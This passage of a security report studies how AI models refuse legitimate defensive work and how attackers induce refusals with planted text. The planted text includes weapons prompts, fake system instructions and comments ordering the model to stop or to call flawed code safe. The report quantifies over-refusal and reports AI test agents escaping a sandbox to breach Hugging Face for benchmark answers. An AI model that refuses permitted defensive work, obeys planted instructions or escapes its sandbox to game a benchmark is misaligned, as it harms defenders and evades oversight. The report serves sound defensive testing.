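Functions that behaved like malware had a much stronger effect. Guzmán Lorenzo added functions that assembled stolen credentials, ransom notes and lists of exploits, and left the code readable. Through the API, Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 each refused in all three runs. Alarming names alone did not cause refusals. Opus 4.6 identified one function as ordinary physics code with a strange name, because its name suggested credential theft but it only calculated the distance between two points. The model refused when it could find no innocent explanation for what the functions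 did, such as running system commands.

This matters more to a malware analyst than the weapons text does, because real malware already contains functions like these.

The wording of the request also had a large effect on refusals. Guzmán Lorenzo gave Opus 4.6 an obfuscated file that contained misleading names but no malware. The model refused none of five ordinary requests to unscramble the code, one of five requests with a practical framing, and all five requests framed as security work. A malware scanner's standing instructions frame every request as security work, so a defender's own instructions could easily cause refusals.

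That last result needs checking because of how Guzmán Lorenzo counted refusals. A program searched each reply for phrases such as "I won't", but also for "malware" and "compromised". A model that complies with a security request may well use those words too, for instance to report that it found no malware. He read ten replies himself, including some to the security-framed request, and agreed with the program on all of them. This is reassuring, but it isn't an independent check, because he also designed the files, ran the tests and knew what he expected to find.

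His results conflict on whether obfuscation makes models more willing to analyse malware. In one exploratory run, scrambling the malware-like functions reversed the refusal, and the model worked through them methodically. Another obfuscated file, which combined malware-like functions with misleading names, drew no refusal in its single run in Claude Code but was refused in all five runs through the API. Opus 4.6 also refused a partly obfuscated file with realistic malware functions. Claude Code's tools may explain the difference from the API, since an agent can unscramble code in steps, but the lack of a refusal in a single run could also be chance.

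### How much a few runs can establish

Suppose that a model refuses a certain file with probability $p$ each time, and that the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no refusals in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that still gives this result at least 5% of the time is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

With no refusals in seven runs, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the refusal rate is 35%. Even if Opus 4.6 refused files with inert text a third of the time, seven tests in a row without a refusal would not be very surprising. For the two files with weapons text, the bound is 78%, so the refusal rate could still be high.

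The same reasoning gives a lower bound when every run ends in a refusal:

$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a model refuses in all three of three runs, its true refusal rate could still be as low as 37%. The table gives these bounds for Guzmán Lorenzo's main results. The bound for one refusal in five runs is calculated from the binomial probability of seeing at most one refusal.

| Content and request | Model and interface | Refusals | One-sided 95% bound on the true rate |
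|---|---|---|---|
| Inert text of several kinds | Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 0 of 7 | At most 35% |
| Readable malware-like functions | Opus 4.6 through the API | 3 of 3 | At least 37% |
| Readable malware-like functions | Haiku 4.5 through the API | 3 of 3 | At least 37% |
| Misleading names, ordinary request | Opus 4.6 through the API | 0 of 5 | At most 45% |
| Misleading names, practical framing | Opus 4.6 through the API | 1 of 5 | At most 66% |
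| Misleading names, security framing | Opus 4.6 through the API | 5 of 5 | At least 55% |
| Obfuscated malware-like functions with misleading names | Opus 4.6 through the API | 5 of 5 | At least 55% |

Small samples are better for showing a large difference than for measuring a rate. There were five runs with the ordinary request and five with the security-framed one, and all five runs counted as refusals were in the security group. If the framing had no effect, the chance of this would be 1 in 252, or 0.4%, because there are 252 ways to choose five runs out of ten. The framing almost certainly changed something, although the keyword count doesn't show whether the model refused or just discussed malware.

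The bounds also cover only the variation between runs on the same material. The seven inert tests used different files, so their bound describes an average over kinds of text that may have very different effects. Three runs on one file are weak evidence about how the model will handle another, and even 300 runs on the first wouldn't help much. A team needs to test many different samples to learn how its scanner handles malware in general.

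### Separating refusals from wrong answers

The other controlled experiment used far more files. In *Acoda*, Rao, Dong and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop language models from analysing proprietary code, so they built a program that alters source code without changing what the code does. They reported success rates of up to 70% on seven models, but counted both refusals and attempts that produced broken code as successes.

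The program can alter code in eight ways. Four are meant to make the model refuse: adding alarming warnings in comments, renaming variables after dangerous things, renaming functions in the same way, and placing insecure code where it never runs. Three others are meant to confuse the model about what the code does. The last inserts markers that models use to end their output, to try to cut the answer short.

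To find good combinations, the program uses a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps the best candidates from each round and combines them. It starts with eight versions of a file, one per alteration, and asks three models to unscramble each version. It scores the replies, keeps the top 15% and combines their alterations. After two rounds, each file contains three alterations. The score for a version on one model is

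$$A = \frac{0.7\,(s_1+s_2) + 0.3\,(s_3+s_4)}{2},$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ measure syntax errors and failed tests in the returned code, and $s_3$ and $s_4$ measure its complexity and similarity to the original. A refusal automatically gets 1 on all four, so $A=1$, the highest possible score. The search therefore favours refusals over misunderstandings.

Rao and colleagues used 100 short Python programs that solve ordinary programming exercises. They reported refusals separately from wrong output for the three models that guided the search, all small coding models from 2023 and 2024. In the table, "random" means they chose the alterations at random, and "search" means they used the genetic algorithm to choose them.

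| Model | Refused, random | Refused, search | Failed tests, random | Failed tests, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 26% | 70% | 54% | 25% |
| CodeGemma 7B | 0% | 0% | 62% | 50% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 21% | 84% | 51% | 14% |

Searching roughly tripled refusals on DeepSeek-Coder and quadrupled them on CodeLlama. CodeGemma never refused, but the combined success rate on it was still 50%, so that rate is very misleading as a measure of refusals. Rao and colleagues attribute the lack of refusals to weak safety training, which they infer partly because CodeGemma's technical report doesn't describe that training in detail.

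Some of the "refusals" may have had nothing to do with safety. Some planted comments order the model to stop, or to reply with a fixed phrase saying there is no code to return, and a model that obeys is following an injected instruction. Rao and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to sort the replies written in prose, and put those that expressed difficulty with the task in the same group as refusals. All the final files contained warning comments, so obedience could account for a sizeable share of the total refusals.

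They then tried the altered programs on seven other models, without searching again. The 70% figure comes from this stage and is for the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. GPT-4o refused in just over 40% of cases. The text doesn't give separate refusal rates for the rest, but a table of returned code allows a rough estimate. One column is headed "Refusal Number", but the caption defines it as the number of replies that contained code. The caption must be right, because the column gives 93 for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and 93 refusals would be impossible with a combined success rate below 70%.

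On this reading, DeepSeek-R1 returned code for 93 of the 100 programs, so it refused at most about seven. Llama 3.3 returned code for 83 and Gemma 3 for only 44. Rao and colleagues suggest that larger models more easily recognise the planted material as irrelevant, and they show DeepSeek-R1 removing insecure code that never runs. But size doesn't explain all the results, since the larger Qwen 2.5 returned code for 57 programs and a much smaller Qwen coding model did so for 78, though the smaller model often sent back the altered program unchanged.

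Crude planted text seems to work best on older models, as Li and colleagues' tests on retrieved documents also suggested. But Rao and colleagues tested no malware, and their tables give no refusal rate for the unaltered programs, which would have shown how many refusals the alterations caused. The alterations probably caused nearly all of them, since the programs only solved exercises.

Neither experiment is a good guide to models released since June 2026, particularly those behind stricter safeguard classifiers. A newer model may be better at recognising a decoy, but a stricter classifier may be more likely to block the file, so the two changes could cancel out or produce more refusals overall. *ALIBI* (2026) covers a different attack, which makes malware look legitimate to the model analysing it, so it is little help in predicting refusals. A team that depends on a recent model should test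 how often that model refuses.

### Testing one's own system

A sound test compares the model's responses to the same file with and without the planted text. If a team tests only the version with the text, it can't tell whether the text caused a refusal or the model would have refused anyway. This is especially important with malware, since Guzmán Lorenzo's results suggest that malicious functions can cause refusals by themselves.

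A third version of the file should contain harmless text of the same length as the trigger, in the same place. Adding a long comment makes the file longer and pushes the malicious code further down, and a scanner that reads only the start of each file could miss the code for that reason alone. If the scanner fails on the third version as often as on the version with the trigger, it has a problem with length, and changing the safeguards won't fix it.

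The set should include both malware and harmless files, drawn from what the system normally receives. Harmless files reveal whether an attacker could use the trigger to hold up legitimate software, which matters if the system fails closed. For the triggers, the team should cover several kinds:

- a request on an unrelated prohibited subject, as in GuardBreaker
- fake system instructions combined with such a request, as in Hades
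- inactive code that resembles an attack
- comments that warn the model not to analyse the file

The triggers don't need hazardous technical detail. If the team has real samples with planted text, it can use those in an isolated environment, so it doesn't have to guess what attackers write. It should use a separate provider account and tell the provider about the test in advance, because a batch of flagged requests could otherwise get the live scanner's account restricted.

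Every file should go through the same pipeline as in production, including the text extraction, standing instructions, model settings, provider filters, retry rules and the code that turns a reply into a decision. Pasting a file into a chat window tests only some of these. The setup can change the result, as when the same model accepted Guzmán Lorenzo's obfuscated file in Claude Code but refused it through the API. The request should also use the same wording as in production, because the security framing strongly affected his results.

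For each run, the team should record what the model or provider returned separately from what the system did next. The returned result could be a correct verdict, a wrong verdict, a written refusal, a block or error from the provider, an answer that stops partway, or a timeout. The system could then release the file, hold it or escalate it. The team should also log which model answered. Rao and colleagues' combined success rate illustrates the problem with using a single "failed" category, because a refusal and a confident wrong answer have different causes and remedies.

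To find refusals, testers can require the verdict in a fixed format and treat any reply without a valid verdict as incomplete. Two people can then read the incomplete replies, and a random sample of the others, without knowing which version of the file each reply came from. This works better than searching for keywords, because words like "malware" also belong in reports that aren't refusals.

#### Choosing the number of files

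Each pair has four possible outcomes, but only two reveal an effect. Let $b$ be the number of pairs in which the system refused only the version with the trigger, and $c$ the number in which it refused only the plain version. With $n$ pairs, the estimated increase in the refusal rate is

$$d = \frac{b-c}{n}.$$

If the trigger had no effect, then whenever the system refused only one version of a file, it would be equally likely to be either version. In a hypothetical test with 100 pairs, the system refuses both versions of three files, only the trigger version of nine, and only the plain version of one. The refusal rate is 4% for the plain versions and 12% for the trigger versions, so $d$ is 8 percentage points. If the trigger had no effect, the probability that at least nine of the ten single refusals would be of the trigger version is about 1.1%, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

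A team that sees no refusals can use the upper bound given earlier to decide how many different files it needs to test. These figures assume that the test files are a random sample of the files the scanner will process.

| Files tested without a refusal | The true refusal rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Repeated runs are still useful, because models can answer the same request differently each time. Three to five runs per file will show whether refusals are consistent or occasional, and so whether retrying is worthwhile. But repeated runs don't replace additional files. Five runs on each of 20 files give 100 results, but only 20 are independent if the system always treats a given file the same way. The simplest solution is to calculate a refusal rate for each file, then compare the two versions across files.

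Even 1% may be too high when the attacker can choose the trigger. Random sampling measures how often a fixed set of triggers works, but an attacker can try many variations and keep the best. In Rao and colleagues' experiment, searching over the same kinds of alteration raised refusals on CodeLlama from 21% to 84%. A team should look at the most successful trigger as well as the average, and retest that trigger on different files, since it may look stronger than it is if it happened to suit the first set.

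The number of refusals matters less when testing the software around the model. Even one file released after a refusal justifies a fix, because an attacker can exploit the fault. A simple test is to replace the model with a stand-in that always returns a refusal, an error or an empty reply. This shows whether the pipeline lets malware through after a refusal, but doesn't measure how easily the real model refuses.

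#### Repeating the test

A result applies to the model, settings and filters the team tested. The team should repeat the full test whenever it changes the model or the standing instructions. Providers can also adjust a safeguard classifier without changing the name of the model behind it, so a smaller test on a fixed schedule is also worthwhile. If the refusal rate had risen to 5%, a test of 59 files would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one refusal.

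Each round should include the same files, so that the team can compare results over time, and some new ones that reflect recent attacks. The team also has to retest the plain versions. If refusals rise equally for plain files and files with triggers, the rise probably comes from the update making the model more cautious about malware in general, not from the planted text.

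## Measuring how often models refuse genuine defensive work

Models also refuse defensive requests when nobody is trying to make them refuse. Security teams need to know how often this happens, partly because attackers can exploit these refusals without planting anything. Teams also need the ordinary refusal rate as a baseline for noticing induced refusals.

Induced refusals are easier to miss when a model already refuses many files. Suppose a scanner checks 500 files a day and the model normally refuses 2% of them, or about ten. If an attacker induces ten more refusals, the team sees about 20. Assuming the files are independent, chance alone would produce 20 or more on only about 0.3% of days. If the model normally refuses 12%, or about 60 files, the same attack raises the total to about 70, and chance alone would produce 70 or more on about 10% of days.

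### Refusals during a student competition

The most detailed figures come from the competition study by Campbell and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers. They collected 2,390 conversations, each with one request and one reply, from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B.

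A program searched the replies for phrases typical of refusals, such as statements that the model can't help or references to its guidelines. It counted 291 refusals, or 12.2% of the replies. Claude refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%.

Other programs sorted the requests by keyword. One looked for 11 terms associated with attacks, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell". Another looked for signs of authorisation, such as "blue team" (the usual name for the defending side) or the name of the competition. A third classified each request by defensive task.

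| Requests | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| With an attack term | 30.5% |
| Without an attack term | 11.2% |
| With a sign of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a sign of authorisation | 11.6% |
| System hardening (making settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse requests with an attack term as requests without one. They also refused more often when a request included signs of authorisation, although the students really were authorised. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to distrust such claims because people who try to jailbreak them often pose as security researchers. A justification may also draw attention to how sensitive the request is.

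In his summary of the study, Campbell adds that models seemed somewhat more willing to help when a student described damage already happening. This effect disappeared if the request also contained attack terms or claims of authorisation.

### How reliable the competition figures are

The study's most obvious limitation is that all three models date from 2024. Providers have since changed both how they train their models and the classifiers they use with them. The study also has weaknesses that don't depend on the age of the models.

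Three of the researchers checked the refusal count by reading 200 replies. The program had labelled 50% of them as refusals, while the readers, by majority vote, labelled 35%. The program's labels matched the majority vote on 80% of the replies. These figures imply that the program wrongly labelled 35 replies as refusals and missed five actual refusals. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published rates are upper bounds.

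That conclusion doesn't quite follow. The program labelled only 12.2% of the full set as refusals, so a sample in which it labelled half must have contained far more of them than the full set did. If the same error rates hold throughout, the true number of refusals is about

$$0.65 \times 291 + 0.05 \times 2{,}099 \approx 294,$$

which is almost exactly the published total. The two kinds of error happen to cancel out. But the estimate of missed refusals depends on just five replies, so the true total could be considerably higher or lower.

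The errors are a bigger problem for the comparisons between groups. The program treated "potentially malicious" and "could be used for" as signs of refusal, but a helpful explanation of malware could easily contain either phrase. This may have inflated the refusal rates for malware analysis and requests with attack terms. Guzmán Lorenzo's keyword count had the same weakness.

It is also unclear how the study treated evasive answers. Campbell describes the 12.2% as outright refusals and says the figure rises when vague, unusable answers are included, but according to the paper, the 12.2% already includes them. The search phrases listed in the paper's appendix would rarely match a vague answer that contains no apology or warning, so the study probably missed many such answers.

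#### Whether the wording caused the refusals

The paper calls requests without attack terms "semantically equivalent" to those with them, but it compared different requests from different students. A student who writes "shell" or "payload" may also be asking for something riskier. The task categories don't solve this, because the programs also assigned them by keyword, and "exploit" counted both as an attack term and as a sign of vulnerability assessment. A proper test would change only the wording of each request. The appendix describes such a test, but the instructions it reproduces remove claims of authorisation and keep the attack terms.

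Attack terms also account for few of the refusals. The published percentages imply that only about 118 requests contained one, and that models refused about 36 of those. The other 255 or so refusals, nearly nine in ten, were of requests without any of these terms. This is why keywords predicted refusals poorly despite the high ratio of 2.72. A team that removed these terms from its requests would avoid only a small share of the refusals.

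Campbell and colleagues tested the effect of authorisation by having a model rewrite requests to remove signs of it, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But they describe these as rewritten versions of refused requests, and because models' responses vary between attempts, some refused requests would succeed on a second try even with no change. Sending the original requests again would have shown how much of the fall was due to chance.

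The groups were also small. Between 100 and 150 requests contained a sign of authorisation, and the list of signs included weak ones such as "our network". The paper's most striking figure is a 50% refusal rate for requests with both an attack term and a sign of authorisation, but the published percentages imply that there were only about ten such requests. The results suggest that claiming authorisation didn't reliably reduce refusals by these models, but they are weak evidence that it increased them.

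#### Whether every request was clearly defensive

Campbell and colleagues count every request as legitimate because it came from a defender in a sanctioned contest. In one of their examples, a defender who wanted to train a team asked for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. A provider that saw only the text might well refuse this legitimate request on purpose.

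*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a milder example, a request to scan a private codebase for common vulnerabilities, which could be routine testing or the start of a break-in. The framework rates requests on five properties: how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how much harm that attack could do, how much the answer would help defenders, how often legitimate users make such requests, and how technically complex the task is. Ratings like these would help researchers separate accidental refusals from those a provider intended, which a single refusal rate combines.

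The high rate for system hardening is harder to explain this way, since hardening is among the most defensive kinds of security work. The paper's text doesn't give the number of requests in each category, so a handful of refusals may account for much of the 43.8%. The study also doesn't show whether refusals harmed the students. The methods section mentions a comparison between each team's refusal rate and its competition score, but the results don't include it.

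The study is still good evidence that models from 2024 refused a noticeable share of real defensive requests and that the share varied greatly with the task. The exact ratios are much less certain, and they aren't a reliable way for a team to predict how its own system will behave.

An older way to measure the problem uses artificial requests. Meta's CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests for language models, includes a false refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses:

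$$\mathrm{FRR} = \frac{\text{harmless requests refused}}{\text{harmless requests sent}}.$$

Campbell and colleagues describe the material as synthetic, in the style of capture-the-flag contests, where players solve security puzzles. Synthetic requests make it easier to control the wording and to know each one is harmless. Students defending systems under attack write messier requests, which are closer to what a security team would send.

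### What providers report about current models

A buyer looking for a current model's over-refusal rate may find one close to zero. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, gives the rate at which the model refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The test covered 16 policy areas and seven languages.

| Model | Through the API, no standing instructions | On the Claude.ai website |
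|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |

We can infer little about security work from these figures, because Anthropic ran the test without the extra safeguards it applies to live traffic. On live traffic, a probe first uses the model's internal activations to flag anything that appears to be about cybersecurity. A safeguard classifier then reads the flagged traffic, and the two results together determine whether to block it. Most of a security team's requests are about cybersecurity, so they are likely to reach the classifier. On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

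Anthropic also measured how often the classifiers blocked defensive work. It sampled real cybersecurity traffic from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly less of this traffic than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's or Sonnet 5's. A team that upgrades to the most capable of these models may therefore see more refusals.

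The sample probably makes the safeguards look better than they would to a malware analyst. It came from people still using Anthropic's models for security work, so it leaves out anyone who gave up because of refusals. It also leaves out sessions that mixed defensive work with more ambiguous work, as many investigations do.

#### Refusals that providers expect

Some over-refusals are deliberate. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless. This "safety margin" makes harmful requests less likely to get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It then added a stricter classifier after Amazon researchers found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities. The new classifier blocked that method more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless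 coding and debugging requests.

In a later post, Anthropic sorted security work into four categories. Fable 5's classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing malware, and high-risk uses that also have a legitimate purpose, such as developing exploits. They should allow many lower-risk uses, although the safety margin catches a large fraction of these. The fourth category, benign uses, includes log analysis, incident response and malware reverse engineering (working out what a malicious program does from its code). Anthropic doesn't intend to block benign uses and says any blocks are likely to be false positives.

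Fable 5.1 lets users search for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely to work without the source. Malware analysts also usually have only the compiled program. They want to know what it does rather than where it is vulnerable, but a classifier could confuse the two tasks.

OpenAI's published figures concern more dangerous requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports results from a test on advanced security work, such as chaining exploits together and bypassing login checks. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, responded to 1.5% of the requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model for vetted defenders, responded to 95%.

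OpenAI meant the general model to refuse such requests, so this result is not a 98.5% over-refusal rate. Vetted defenders can also use a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual cybersecurity filters, and that version still responded to only 2% of the requests. The model's own training must therefore account for nearly all the refusals in this test, and removing the filters alone would hardly help.

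Some practitioners have responded by avoiding newer models. Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, told SC Media that he still uses Claude Opus 4.6 for security work because the safeguards on later models increasingly block legitimate analysis. This is one person's experience, but Axios also reports that many defenders have run into high refusal rates across the leading models.

Refusal rates can differ between customers who use the same model. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make the model refuse a broader range of requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk. A team that sends large amounts of malware to a model could conceivably be flagged, so another customer's refusal rate may be a poor guide to its own.

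### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, safeguards interfered with the investigation of a real break-in at Hugging Face. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) recounts that the intruders were AI agents OpenAI was testing. They had escaped from a restricted environment and were looking for the answers to a hacking benchmark. The break-in lasted from 9 to 13 July. According to a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with hacking benchmarks.

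Hugging Face didn't know who was behind the attack when it published its first account on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that language models had helped detect the intrusion by sorting real warning signs from everyday noise. Investigators then had a log of more than 17,000 events, far too many to read quickly by hand. They wanted AI agents to reconstruct the timeline, find traces that would identify the intruder elsewhere, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoy activity.

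The team first used leading commercial models through the providers' APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large numbers of real attack commands and exploit payloads. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that the team ran on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

The disclosure didn't name the commercial models. Forlini reports that Hugging Face, in a longer account published on 27 July, identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they had refused a large part of the work. According to the same account, the intruding agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Investigators still have to examine failed actions to confirm that they failed, so an automated attacker can create a lot of work for defenders and give their model many more chances to refuse.

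These refusals were unintended. The agents were trying to get benchmark answers, and the commands they left in the log were enough to trigger the safeguards.

The case is weaker evidence of how much harm the refusals did. Hugging Face said that AI analysis had taken hours instead of the usual days, but the disclosure of 16 July doesn't give the time lost to the refusals. The company had a capable replacement and the hardware to run it, so the delay may have been short. A smaller organisation might have had to read the log by hand. Hugging Face also said that it wasn't arguing against safeguards on commercial models and that it was passing its experience on to the providers.

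The refusals seem to conflict with the competition study, where log analysis was the only task that models never refused. The difference is probably due to the material submitted. A student can ask how to search a log for failed logins without including any attack code, whereas Hugging Face sent the attacker's actual commands. Providers' safeguards also changed between 2024 and 2026. A team that tests its model with questions about logs, but no real attack logs, could get a misleadingly low refusal rate.

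By Anthropic's own standards, the blocks were probably mistakes. On 4 July, five days before the break-in began, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on an Anthropic post that listed log analysis and incident response as benign. Fable 5 had returned to general use on 1 July with the stricter classifier. That classifier may have contributed to the blocks, but Hugging Face hasn't said which safeguard blocked which request.

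Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied publicly to Hugging Face's account. Seven weeks after the break-in, it loosened the safeguards in Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks some tasks less often, including incident response and containment. Hugging Face was doing this kind of work, but there is no evidence that the incident prompted the change. Anthropic also warns that the classifiers will still block some harmless uses.

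### How refusals add up over a long investigation

An investigation like Hugging Face's requires many requests, so even a low refusal rate can cause trouble. If a model refuses each step with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, the chance of completing $n$ steps without a refusal is

$$P = (1-p)^n.$$

At a refusal rate of 2% per step, the chance of completing a 50-step investigation without a refusal is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%. The table gives this chance at several rates, including the 0.34% from Anthropic's general test and the 12.2% from the student competition.

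| Refusal rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 0.34% | 97% | 84% | 51% |
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 12.2% | 27% | 0.1% | Almost zero |

To have a 95% chance of completing 50 steps without a refusal, a team would need a model that refuses only about 0.1% of steps. Testing for a rate that low takes thousands of requests, so most teams can't rule out refusals in a long investigation and have to plan for them.

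Suppose a team divides a log of 17,000 events into batches of 100 and sends each batch to a model. At a 2% refusal rate, the model would refuse three or four of the 170 batches on average, and the chance of no refusals would be about 3%. If the software skipped the refused batches, the finished timeline would lack 300 or 400 events. The gaps would probably fall around the most alarming attack commands, where the team most needs a complete record.

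The steps in a real investigation are not independent, because all the requests concern the same attack. Campbell and colleagues found that refusals cluster among requests with similar meanings. They looked at the ten requests closest in meaning to each request. For refused requests, 32.7% of these neighbours had also been refused, compared with 12.3% for requests that were not refused.

When refusals cluster in certain investigations, an investigation is more likely to finish without one than the formula suggests. In the extreme case, the model would refuse every step of 2% of investigations and no steps of the other 98%. A team should therefore record refusals by investigation as well as by request, because the same average rate could mean a few refusals in many investigations or complete refusal in a few.

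### What to record in everyday use

The most useful baseline comes from a team's own traffic. A team that counts only explicit refusals will underestimate the rate, because safeguards can also shorten or weaken an answer, or pass the request to another model.

When Fable 5.1 falls back to Opus 4.8, a simple count would record the downgrade as a success. The team should count downgrades separately, but not as refusals, since the older model's answer may be adequate.

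Providers can restrict a model's answers without any sign in the response. Anthropic, for example, launched Fable 5 with invisible safeguards on requests about developing advanced language models, rather than security work. In an announcement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company called this the wrong trade-off and promised a visible fallback, with a reason for each refusal through the API.

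Regular tests can help a team detect this if they include files and logs the team has already analysed by hand. If the model stops mentioning findings it used to report, that is evidence of a problem, even when every reply looks normal. The cause could be an ordinary decline in quality rather than a safeguard, so the next step is to ask the provider.

A partial answer can describe a suspicious file in general terms but omit details that an analyst needs, such as the address the malware contacts. Software can catch some of these answers by checking whether each required field has a value.

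The log should link all attempts at the same task. An analyst who rephrases a question four times before getting an answer has met four refusals but completed one task, while another may give up after one refusal and do the work by hand. For each task, the log should show whether the model eventually completed it, how long that took, and who finished the work if the model didn't. These records would show how much time was lost to refusals, a figure missing from Hugging Face's first account.

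Each entry also needs the date, the type of task, the account, the version of the standing instructions and a fingerprint of the input, so that the team can compare similar cases. A jump in refusals across all tasks on one date suggests a change by the provider, while a jump confined to files from one sender is a reason to look for planted triggers. The log may contain malware and stolen credentials, so the team should restrict access to it and keep its text away from other models unless those models treat it as untrusted content.

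## Handling a refusal so that nothing goes unexamined

Once a team can recognise refusals, it has to decide what its software does after each one. The decision matters most when a model screens files in bulk, because no analyst is watching the replies. In an invented example, a company sends a model 10,000 files a day, of which 20 are malicious. The model refuses 1% of the 9,980 harmless files, or about 100. Triggers planted by attackers also make it refuse half of the malicious files, or ten. In this example, the model correctly judges every file it doesn't refuse.

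The company then gets about 110 refusals a day, ten of which conceal malware.

### Running checks that cannot refuse

Ordinary security software has no safety training, so a comment about weapons doesn't stop it. Socket made this point about the Hades malware, in the passage that Schneier on Security reposted. It listed several checks that still work:

- YARA rules, which search a file for known patterns
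- entropy checks, which look for the randomness typical of encrypted or packed code
- parsing, which breaks code down into its grammatical structure
- string extraction and deobfuscation
- rules about behaviour

A team can also run the file in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what the file does. The team should run these checks on every file and use the findings even when the model returns nothing.

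After the Hades attacks, Socket also advised defenders to check Python environments for startup files that execute code, recent downloads of the Bun JavaScript runtime, unfamiliar copies of the malicious script and new compiled extensions, according to SC Media. This advice is based on real samples, so it should work well against the same campaign, but attackers can change file names and tools in the next one. Socket's broader claim that conventional checks still work is an expert judgement, given without detection rates. The best support for it is Endor Labs' quick quarantine of six Hades packages, which didn't depend on a model reading the code.

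Conventional checks can also miss malware. SC Media reports that some Hades packages hid the malicious step in a compiled extension, where a scan of the Python source would miss it. Another package contained only a loader that searched for a separately installed payload, so a scanner that checked the package alone might find little wrong. The malware can also wipe itself when it detects a sandbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hades malware campaign now tricks AI bots*, so an uneventful sandbox run is weak evidence that a file is safe.

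Even so, these checks may be the best value for money. Juraj Janosik, who leads ESET's AI work, told Help Net Security (*Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, 2026) that some of them may be cheaper, easier to set up and more reliable than complex AI models. Suppose that, in the example, they catch 12 of the 20 malicious files, including six of the ten that the model would refuse. Then only four malicious files, instead of ten, depend on how the software handles a refusal.

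### Keeping the file separate from the instructions

The next step is to make refusals less likely. Fetterman recommends building pipelines that always treat text inside a sample as evidence and never as an instruction. The simplest way is to put the file in its own marked section of the request and tell the model not to trust anything in it, but models don't follow such instructions reliably.

Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested this in *ALIBI* (July 2026), which has the same name as the paper on disguised malware mentioned earlier. They studied four tools that use language models to find security flaws in code. An attacking model wrote comments falsely claiming that flawed code was safe, then used each tool's explanation of its verdict to revise them for up to five rounds. The table shows how often the attack turned a correct warning into a false "safe" verdict.

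| Tool | No defence | Told to distrust comments | Separate analysis without comments | Comments filtered beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVul | 97.4% | 93.9% | 49.6% | 2.5% |
| VulnLLM-R | 91.2% | 93.8% | 0% | 2.8% |
| Vul-RAG | 95.5% | 42.3% | 49.5% | 0.4% |
| VulTrial | 100% | 99.0% | 96.2% | 0.6% |

The instruction made a real difference only to Vul-RAG. The tools often labelled the comments untrusted but still relied on their false claims. Analysing a comment-free copy in a separate request worked better, but only if later stages kept the result. In VulTrial, several agents debate each suspected flaw and one is assigned to defend the code, so the debate kept overturning the sound analysis.

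The filter's results look best, but the comparison favours it because Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested it on the attacker's strongest existing comments, whereas the attacker could adapt to the other defences. The filter was also a language model, so a planted trigger could make it refuse too.

All these figures are for false verdicts, not refusals. Instructions may help even less against refusals, because the team's instructions to the main model don't bind a safeguard classifier that screens the request separately.

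Guzmán Lorenzo also found that changing the task worked better than adding a warning. In his tests on scrambled code, misleading names survived in all nine runs where the prompt told the model to check them. When he asked for a fresh implementation instead, they survived in at most one of five runs on each of two programs. This suggests that a team should change what the model receives and has to produce, rather than rely on warnings.

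The paper on disguised malware, also called *ALIBI*, still recommends a careful prompt. The prompt would tell the model to be suspicious of claims that a file is legitimate and to check them against the file's structure, for example by checking whether a supposedly signed program contains a signature. The recommendation draws on Claude's reasoning in the paper's tests. The attack never changed Claude's verdict from "malicious" to clean, but it did lower some verdicts to "suspicious". A pipeline that acts only on "malicious" verdicts would let those files through.

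### Removing text and keeping the evidence

Removing comments from a script before the model sees it prevents those comments from causing a refusal. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026), a report on scripts that claim to be benign, recommends doing this and replacing variable names with neutral ones. It calls comment removal highly effective, but its experiment measured the effect of adding comments and did not test a pipeline that removes them.

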